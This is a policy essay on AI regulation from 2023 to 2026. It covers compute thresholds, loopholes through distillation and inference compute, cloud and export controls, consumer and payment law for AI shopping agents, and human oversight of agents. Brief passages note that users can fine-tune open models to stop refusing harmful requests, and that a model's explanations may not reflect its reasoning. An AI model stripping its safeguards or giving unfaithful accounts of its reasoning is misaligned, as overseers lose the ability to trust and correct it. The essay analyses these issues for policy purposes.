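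Both readings fit the history, but not equally for every part of the Act. The draft's dependence on a single purpose was a mistake that its drafters could have avoided with information available in 2021, and lawmakers corrected it. The computing threshold was a guess, but lawmakers made it adjustable. The market trigger is the hardest to change because it follows from the EU's legal powers and from a wish to protect research. The Commission also cannot change it on its own, as it can the threshold.

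## Rules tied to large training runs and hosted access, 2023 to 2026

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations reflected a common view of the industry in 2023. It assumed that a dangerous model came from one enormous training run that few companies could afford, and that people used the model through the developer's servers, where the developer could monitor them and cut them off. If so, regulators could find risky models by looking for large training runs, and could expect developers to stop misuse. Both assumptions described GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, fairly well, but they became less accurate over the next three years.

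### How the thresholds work

Training adjusts a model's weights as the model processes data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week, or about 4,000 for three months.

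Regulators chose training compute as their measure largely because of scaling laws, the regular relationship researchers had found between a model's training compute and its performance. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and more people are likely to rely on it. Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. The measure also spares small firms, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

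| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence of passing it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test, report and secure the model | In force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and a cost of $100 million | Safety plan and duty of reasonable care | Vetoed September 2024 |
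| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10^26, closed weights only | Licence to export the weights | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety documents and incident reports | In force |

The American threshold was meant for the next generation of models, while the European one also covered the leading models of the time. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 operations and none known to be above 10^26.

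### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, as well as models made by heavily fine-tuning one of these (training it further, usually on a smaller set of data). Developers would have had to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who did not.

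According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), critics said that no research linked 10^26 operations to catastrophic risk, and most supporters agreed that the number was only a rough proxy. Critics also expected the bill to cover ordinary models as computing became cheaper, so legislators added the $100 million condition.

A May 2024 draft had addressed the opposite problem of powerful models that need less computation. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to match a model trained in 2024 with 10^26 operations. This wording would have kept up with better training methods. But developers would have had to predict a model's benchmark scores to know whether the law applied to them, and legislators dropped the wording.

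On 12 September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost certainly did not cover o1-mini.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he asked whether the law should rely on the cost and number of computations or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

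o1-mini supports the warning about small models, at least where coding ability matters. The alternative of judging actual risk is less convincing. EU lawmakers had already found that a general-purpose model has no fixed use to assess. And before any test results exist, someone has to decide which developers must test their models, which is little more than what the threshold in SB 1047 did.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. Its duties were lighter, but the way of choosing who had them was largely the same, which suggests that the threshold was not the decisive objection to SB 1047.

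### More ability from the same count

Developers can make a model more capable without a larger main training run in at least three ways.

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. This stage follows the main training run, called pre-training. When governments first set thresholds, pre-training was thought to take about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages took 10% to 20% of training compute and expected that share to grow, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

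A compute threshold can miss growth in the later stages of training if the law doesn't count them. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training, partly because later stages used so little compute. That reason weakened within months as those stages grew. The preamble to the EU AI Act says that fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data count too, and California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even a complete count could understate what a model can do, because reinforcement learning may add more ability per operation than pre-training does.

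A second way is to use more computation each time the model answers. The model might write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce a thousand solutions and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, might then perform like one trained with 10^26, ten times the threshold. The extra computation doesn't count toward the threshold because it takes place after training.

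The estimate is rough because it comes from experiments not designed to measure this tradeoff. Gains usually level off beyond that point, except in mathematics and coding. If an answer normally costs one cent, a thousand times the computation costs about $10, which would be too much for most chatbot users but very little for someone trying to break into a bank's computers.

The third way is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces examples and developers train a smaller "student" on them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut training compute by up to about ten times, although in one set of experiments they cite, the best students needed 60% less. At the upper figure, a student trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could match a model that took 5 × 10^25, and only the second would exceed the EU threshold. A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold,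 keep it in-house and sell only the student. The developer would still have to notify the Commission about the teacher, but might avoid most of the AI Act's other duties because it never sold that model.

Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, and thought these improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Their forecast looks too cautious for mathematics and coding, where OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 only a few months after o1 came out. But developers can apply the same methods to their largest models, so a compute threshold may still cover the leading companies even when some of their products fall below it.

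Counting training compute may not work for some future systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what would happen if a model kept learning from its work after release. If every use counted as training, nearly any popular model would eventually pass the threshold, but if no use counted, a model could improve indefinitely without reaching it.

### The case for a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. They argue that a developer whose model passes one should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and that the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Used this way, a threshold that catches a harmless model only adds some paperwork and testing for its developer. The EU lets a provider contest the result by showing from a model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite passing 10^25 FLOP, under guidelines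 described in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model that falls below the threshold because training it took only about 10^24 operations. The power to designate is a useful backstop, but officials must first learn about a small model and investigate it, and they were supposed to be able to use the threshold to decide where to look.

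Defenders add that regulators can move the threshold, but it is not obvious in which direction. Better training methods let smaller runs produce the same ability, which is a reason to lower it. But the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to go from 10^25 to 10^26 in under two years, and cheaper chips let more firms train at any given level. Both trends are reasons to raise the threshold, so that regulators can concentrate on the leading models. A single threshold can both cover ordinary large models that don't need the scrutiny and miss unusually capable small ones that do.

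None of the training thresholds in the table appears to have changed by early December 2026. The Commerce Department could have changed the threshold in the 2023 order, but it was still 10^26 when President Trump revoked the order. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The July amendments to the AI Act summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not include a new figure, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in September.

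California made its threshold harder to revise. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027, so any change will require a new law.

The filter is therefore easy to apply, but there is little evidence so far that regulators will keep it up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead impose duties on large AI developers as companies, regardless of which of their models turns out to be dangerous.

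### Watching users through the server

A developer that hosts its own model can use automated filters to block harmful requests, such as requests for help writing malicious software, before staff decide whether to close the account. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar check at the companies that rent out computing power. The United States would require cloud providers to identify customers who buy enough computing for advanced AI, much as banks must identify their account holders. The 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to propose such a rule for foreign customers, and the department did so in January 2024.

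Identifying customers is easiest for training, because only a few will book thousands of chips for months. Running a finished model involves vast numbers of small requests, many sent by programs, and a user can split suspicious work among several accounts. Ansari also points out that checks on this use would intrude more on privacy, because a record of everything a company's employees asked a model reveals much more than a record that the company rented 10,000 chips.

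Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use at a major provider. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater scored seven of the 20 methods and gave five of them the same rating.

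### When anyone can download the model

This monitoring doesn't cover people who run an open model themselves, and they can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Someone who runs both the model and an agent program on their own computer sends no requests to an AI company. If the agent program runs on their computer but uses a hosted model, the model's developer still sees the requests, though it may not see everything the program does with the answers.

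The effect on safety depends on how capable the downloadable models are. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The two estimates come from different tests, but both suggest that once an ability appears in a hosted model, people can download a model with a similar ability within months.

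Rules that rely on hosted access can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but are unlikely to prevent it. The delay has some value if defenders use it, for example by using the new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can download a similar one. Monitoring still covers the strongest models on the market and everyone who prefers a hosted service, but it is weakest against determined attackers, who can choose an unmonitored model.

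Some users of open models remain within reach of regulation. The largest models typically need more memory than a home computer has, so many people run them on rented machines, and the owners of those machines could identify their customers. Ansari notes that compression is making this less dependable, because abilities that once needed a data centre can increasingly fit on consumer hardware.

The American government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined the two assumptions of 2023. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. It did not cover open weights, which anyone abroad could already download. After protests from industry and allied countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control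 agency, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so its effectiveness was never tested.

### Renting chips from abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever those companies operate. Guidance in May 2026 confirmed that the requirement still applied to their foreign subsidiaries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But these rules covered the shipment of chips, on the assumption that anyone who wants to use a chip must take delivery of it. A Chinese developer could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet.

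Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes a rule that addresses this gap and took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in the embargoed countries or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is based there. A licence is also needed if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

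The rule treats computing power as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that level, and at full speed they would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations. The rule counts the capacity available to these customers, whether they use it to train or run a model. It therefore avoids the main weakness of training thresholds, because a developer gains nothing by moving computation from training a model to running it.

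BIS (2026) presents the rule as a response to rapid advances in cloud computing. But companies were renting out computing power over the internet long before 2022, so such rentals were foreseeable when the original controls were drafted. Although the rental market for AI chips has grown enormously since then, the gap in the controls had little to do with a sudden capability shift. Whether the earlier rentals were lawful is also in dispute, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about them contestable.

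Firms can also arrange their business to stay under the new threshold. Capacity at several sites counts together if the sites share resources and work as a unified whole, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. A customer might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected companies. The rule applies only if the exporter knows about the prohibited use, so enforcement will depend heavily on how carefully data centres identify their customers and those customers' owners.

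The rule may also affect open models, since the best of them are Chinese. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Slower releases would widen the gap between open and closed models and give rules based on hosted access more time to work, though only for abilities that no downloadable model already has.

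## Rules for chatbots and human shoppers when agents act, 2024 to 2026

Compute thresholds and export controls apply to the companies that build and run large models. Other laws protect the people who use the finished product, and the drafters of many of these laws imagined a person at a screen who sees a notice that the chatbot is a machine, reads the price and presses a button to pay. An AI agent can do the reading and paying for that person, and it can also deal with people who are not its developer's customers.

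Suppose a traveller in California tells an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for under $400, and gives it a debit card number. The agent emails several travel agencies. An employee of a small agency in Lisbon offers a fare of $380 each way plus $140 in charges, and correctly states the total as $900. The agent mistakes $380 for the full price, accepts the offer and pays the bill. The traveller is unlikely to get the money back under any of the four sets of rules below.

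| Rule | Who must act | Whom it protects | Effect on the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The agent's provider | Anyone the agent deals with directly | The employee should learn that an AI is writing |
| California's SB 243 | The operator of a companion chatbot | The chatbot's users | None, because a shopping agent is not a companion |
| Price disclosure rules | The seller | The buyer | None, because the seller stated the total |
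| US Regulation E | The traveller's bank | The account holder | The payment probably counts as authorised |

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. The Act never uses the word "agent", and the Commission considered adding agents through the 2026 amendment but decided against it, according to the legal news site Conventus Law. The Commission dealt with them in guidance instead.

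The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that Article 50 covers agents that deal with people while making bookings, negotiating contracts or buying things. The wording of the Act allows this reading because it protects the "natural persons concerned", whether or not they are the provider's customers. The employee in Lisbon is therefore covered if the provider also sells the agent in the EU. A law that required notice only to users would not have covered her or the landlords contacted by a flat-hunting agent.

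A provider often can't know in advance whether its agent will deal with a person or a program. The traveller's agent, for example, can't tell which will answer an agency's email. Under the guidelines, the provider in such cases should build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, including someone who represents a company. A label at the top of an email would be enough, but a sentence in the provider's terms and conditions or a hidden mark that only software can read would not.

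Under the guidelines, the agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. This could help the employee more than the AI label, since she would know whom to contact about a doubtful order. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI, so a provider could argue in court that it has no duty to name its customer. Some customers would also prefer not to have their agent name them to every agency it asks for a quote.

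The guidelines exclude exchanges between machines whose output is not intended to reach a person. The duty would not have applied if the Lisbon agency had used its own AI to answer in such an exchange. This exclusion makes sense for a rule against deceiving people, but the rule will cover less trade as more sellers use agents too.

Article 50 does little for the traveller, who already knows that the agent is software. Under the guidelines, agents should identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as when a payment needs authorisation. This reminds the traveller that an AI is acting, but doesn't require the agent to ask before spending more than $400.

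### Companion chatbots and children

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. These are AI systems that respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by maintaining a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes software that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it doesn't cover an ordinary shopping agent.

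That is reasonable, because the legislators behind SB 243 were trying to prevent a different harm. One of the bill's supporters was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with companion chatbots on Character.AI. Under SB 243, an operator must tell users that a companion is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must by default remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing the child sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

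The law's assumptions about the business still hold for companion chatbots. A child types messages to a chatbot, and the operator runs it, can see the conversation and can change how it responds. Other people's use of agents to book flights does not stop children from using companions. A rule about companions would be too narrow if it missed companions that harm children, but the fact that it doesn't cover shopping agents is no evidence of that.

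The EU guidelines also address vulnerable users. If a system may interact with children, they must be able to understand its notices. One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary for children, for people in distress and for AI companions to which users may become attached. The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the guidelines limit this to cases with almost no doubt and do not let providers rely on it when vulnerable people may be using the system. A provider of a chatbot for the general public cannot omit the notice by arguing that everyone knows what a chatbot is.

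Notices are probably the weakest part of this protection. A teenager can know that a companion is software and still depend on it, and Character.AI already displayed a disclaimer when Garcia's son was using it. The suicide procedure is more promising because it doesn't depend on whether the user has been fooled.

SB 243 may also adapt fairly well to agents, since its definition depends on what a system can do, and a companion chatbot that can also book flights still meets it. The law is more vulnerable to a change in how people obtain companion chatbots, because its duties fall on an operator, and a teenager who runs an open model at home has no operator.

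### Prices and advertising

American and European rules require sellers of air tickets to show the full price, including taxes and unavoidable charges. The Lisbon agency did so, but the traveller never saw the offer, so the rule did not make the traveller any safer. The steering-wheel rule has the same problem in a self-driving car.

The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, by the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, argues that this problem affects most of consumer law. Rules on false advertising, loan terms and food labels all assume that a person thinks about a purchase at some point while making it. When an agent chooses what to buy and when, a person may never think about the purchase.

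Yet the authors accept that agents can compare vast numbers of offers and work through terms of service that most people can't get through. The full-price rule is still useful because an agent can compare totals only if sellers state them. Rules about type size or the position of a warning may matter less when software reads the text behind the page. The $900 purchase went wrong because the agent misread an accurate offer, so a stricter duty on the seller might not have prevented the mistake.

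Bartholomew and Becher worry more about whose interests an agent serves. A large retailer could offer an agent that favours the retailer's own products, and customers may find a biased algorithm harder to detect than a biased salesperson. They propose standard labels, checked by outside auditors, showing which sources an agent uses and whether it favours certain sellers. They also propose letting customers move their shopping history to a competing agent and switch off automatic buying.

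The labels would inform people when they choose an agent, a decision they still make themselves. The Regulatory Review article also recommends that any such law expire unless legislators renew it, much as Ohm proposed for surveillance laws, though here shoppers would have to lobby for renewal.

### Who authorised the payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, limit how much people lose when someone else takes money from their bank account. For example, a customer whose debit card is stolen generally loses no more than $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft.

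The protection applies only to "unauthorized" transfers. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device can be a debit card, a PIN or another means of starting a payment, according to *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the regulation.

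The traveller seems to lose however the regulation is read. The text reproduced by the law-monitoring service Lexaris defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is only a tool, no other person started the payment, so the traveller did. If the company behind the agent started it, the exclusion applies because the traveller had given that company the card number. The traveller also received a ticket, which is arguably a benefit.

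Lawyers and industry groups disagree about how settled the law is on liability for payments made by AI agents. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers it largely settled that, between customer and bank, customers who give their credentials to a person or an AI are responsible for the payments that follow, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. But Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, says it is uncertain how the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 applies to agents.

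Goodwin's reading fits the text better for a simple mistake like the traveller's. Banks have more reason to worry about criminals who hijack an agent. The customer never gave the hijacker the card or authority to use it, so the bank might have to refund the money.

In *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Clemens argues that Regulation E as written would leave customers without their usual dispute rights whenever an agent is involved. That goes too far, because Regulation E also lets customers dispute an incorrect transfer. If the agency had charged $1,900 for the $900 ticket, the traveller should still be able to complain to the bank. But Clemens is right that there is a gap when an agent orders the wrong item or accepts a price that a person would have recognised as a mistake. He wants the CFPB to state that customers who authorise an agent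 do not give up all their rights to have errors corrected.

A credit card would probably not help much. American law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a payment can count as authorised if the user appeared to have authority. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for something the seller did not deliver as agreed, but the Lisbon agency delivered what it had offered.

The exclusion in Regulation E was reasonable when the person holding the card was a relative or an employee. The customer chose that person, could judge how careful they were and could ask them for the money back, while the bank could not know what the customer had told them. Customers are much less able to judge how often an AI agent misreads an offer, and the company that supplies the agent is better able to reduce its errors. Making the bank pay would place the loss on another party that cannot prevent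 it, since the bank sees only a $900 payment to a travel agency.

The traveller could ask the Lisbon agency for a refund, but getting one may depend on the terms of the ticket. The only other party to turn to is the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin sees the greatest risk in disputes between users and these companies, which Regulation E does not clearly resolve. British and American regulators, however, say that firms are responsible for what their agents do.

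On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a more direct approach, a draft Digital Fairness Act with an article on consumer contracts that AI agents make, according to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes. The draft would require settings that let consumers control an agent and would make companies disclose conflicts of interest, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to it. A setting that blocked every payment above $400 would have stopped the purchase, even if the agent misread the offer.

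### Amazon and Perplexity

Shops may also want to refuse agents. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Browsers normally send websites a short text that identifies them. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

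On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a letter accusing it of covert intrusion and demanding that it stop (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued four days later. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that the complaint focused on Perplexity's failure to disclose when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping for a real person.

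Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the federal hacking law, and a similar California law. Both laws target the intruder, but it is less clear who counts as the intruder when an agent is involved.

In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its assistant from shopping on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later and cancelled it on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law because the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's argument could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

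Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The court's latest ruling, on 10 September 2026, left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues because the August decision concerned only the temporary order.

The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and to the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. One of those facts was that Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers. In 2016 the same court had ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept using its customers' Facebook accounts, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop. A case about an agent that runs entirely in its developer's data centre might look more like that one.

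Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine how much a provider helps its users. Past some undefined point, the provider would count as the one acting. Developers could then choose where to run their software partly for the legal effect, even if customers noticed no difference.

The decision also left Amazon free to set rules for its customers by contract. On 21 September, Amazon filed a revised complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Muse users saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate terms the users had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that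 Muse cannot see passwords.

Article 50 would not clearly help a shop in Amazon's position, even in Europe, because it requires informing people, and an agent browsing a web store usually deals only with the store's computers. Contract terms can fill this gap, but they bind the customer. Goldman notes that if courts enforce such terms strictly, people could face legal claims for sending an agent to a site without checking whether the site allowed it. But a shop cannot keep out software it has clearly refused if courts ignore the terms.

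Amazon also has a commercial reason to object. It complains that agents bypass the shopping pages it personalises for each customer, and those pages are worth less to Amazon if a program browses them instead. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. If agents followed the same rule, shops would decide which agents their customers could use, including agents that compete with the shop's own.

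## The EU AI Act applied to agents, 2025 to 2026

Article 50 of the AI Act requires little more for the people an agent contacts than a notice that they are dealing with an AI. The Act's more demanding duties, such as testing and human oversight, depend on a system's purpose or its model's capabilities. The Commission and its critics agree that these duties can apply to agents, but the critics doubt that companies can carry them out.

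### The Commission's position

The EU has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a guidance page for companies, says the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes it a system, so the rules for both models and systems apply. In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, likewise said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*.

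The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy", whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that books a flight meets that definition.

The Commission is more cautious on questions beyond whether the Act covers agents. It calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary", and the AI Office has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents.

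### What the drafters took for granted

*Regulating AI Agents*, by Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt, attributes the Act's poor fit with agents to three unstated assumptions: that a system has clear limits when people start using it, that its risks stay much the same afterwards, and that different parties develop, supply and use it.

Agents strain all three. A customer can change what an agent can do by connecting it to a payroll system. The agent's risks vary with each new task. If something goes wrong, the cause may lie with the model's developer, the firm that built the agent, the supplier of a tool or the customer.

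An agent that does well in one workplace can fail in another, which makes it hard to assess once and for all. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to people who asked. An improved version did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

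### An office assistant ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells an AI assistant for general office work. It can read email, edit documents and search the web. An employer with 400 applications for one job tells the assistant to rank them and shortlist ten.

The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but this seller never mentioned recruitment. Under the 2021 proposal, that omission would probably have been enough to avoid the high-risk duties.

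The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would largely prevent that. If a seller presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the seller's advertising or examples promote them. The result for the assistant depends on how the company sells it:

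| How the seller presents the assistant | Is it high-risk? | Who is the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| For any office task, with no exclusions | Yes | The seller |
| The terms forbid recruitment, but a demonstration shows it sorting CVs | Yes | The seller |
| All the materials clearly exclude recruitment | Only if the employer changes its purpose | The employer |

The system would still be high-risk if a recruiter made the final decision, because under the draft the ranking only has to appreciably influence who gets the job. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as converting CVs to a standard format, but the seller could not use this exemption by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent extracts each applicant's skills, another scores them and a third writes the shortlist, the European Commission would treat all three as a single high-risk system.

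In the last row of the table, the employer takes over the provider's duties and would need the seller's help to perform them. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a 2026 amendment that requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that customers should not turn its system into a high-risk one. A seller that excluded recruitment well enough to avoid being the provider has probably met that condition too, so it could withhold information the employer needs to perform its duties.

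That outcome is defensible if it leads employers to respect the exclusion and buy a proper recruitment tool, but harsher if one recruiter types the request without having read the exclusion. It is also unclear whether a single instruction changes a system's intended purpose. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on when a customer becomes a provider.

Under the first row, the seller of an assistant with no exclusions would have to meet the high-risk requirements for recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and the other listed uses, much as under the Council's 2022 draft. Many sellers will probably exclude every listed use instead, which would move more responsibility to their customers. The guidelines are only a draft, and would not bind the courts even when final.

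### Overseeing hundreds of steps

If the assistant is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it works. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Suppose the assistant opens each application, checks the applicant's work history online and records a score. For 400 applicants that is 1,200 steps, not counting emails about missing certificates. A recruiter who approved every step would save little time. A recruiter who looked only at the shortlist could reorder the ten names, but would not notice a strong applicant whom the assistant dropped at step 500 because it confused two companies with similar names. Pressing a stop button would not recall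 a rejection email that had already been sent. The assistant's notes may not help much either, since research cited in *Regulating AI Agents* found that a model's explanation does not always reflect the reasoning behind its answer.

The study concludes that the Act naively assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for recruitment, because only a few of the 1,200 steps affect an applicant directly. The seller could have the assistant hold every email and rejection until a recruiter approves it, record the evidence for each low score, and pick a random sample of rejected applications for the recruiter to read. These precautions would take some time but preserve most of the benefit. They would help much less with an agent that has to act within seconds, or one whose individual steps all look harmless.

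A more serious weakness is that the Act places the lightest duties on the employer, which chooses the agent's tools and permissions. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for its customer, the employer, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act does not clearly require customers to carry them out. The employer must still follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk appears. If the instructions recommend reading 40 rejected applications and the recruiter reads none, a court would have to decide whether the general duty to follow instructions covers that recommendation.

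### Gaps in coverage and duties that are hard to perform

Many of the study's other criticisms concern duties that apply to agents but are hard to carry out. For example, providers of high-risk systems must achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy. A bank can check a credit-scoring system against the record of who repaid, but there is no correct order against which to check a system that ranks ten job applicants. The Act also requires robustness, which suits agents better, but the measures it suggests are mainly backups and fail-safes. These help when a component breaks but do little about an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy. The duty to manage risks throughout a system's life is more helpful, though it covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce.

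Ordinary software that ranks CVs already had the accuracy problem, because CV ranking has no correct answer. Agents make the problem worse by taking on more open-ended work.

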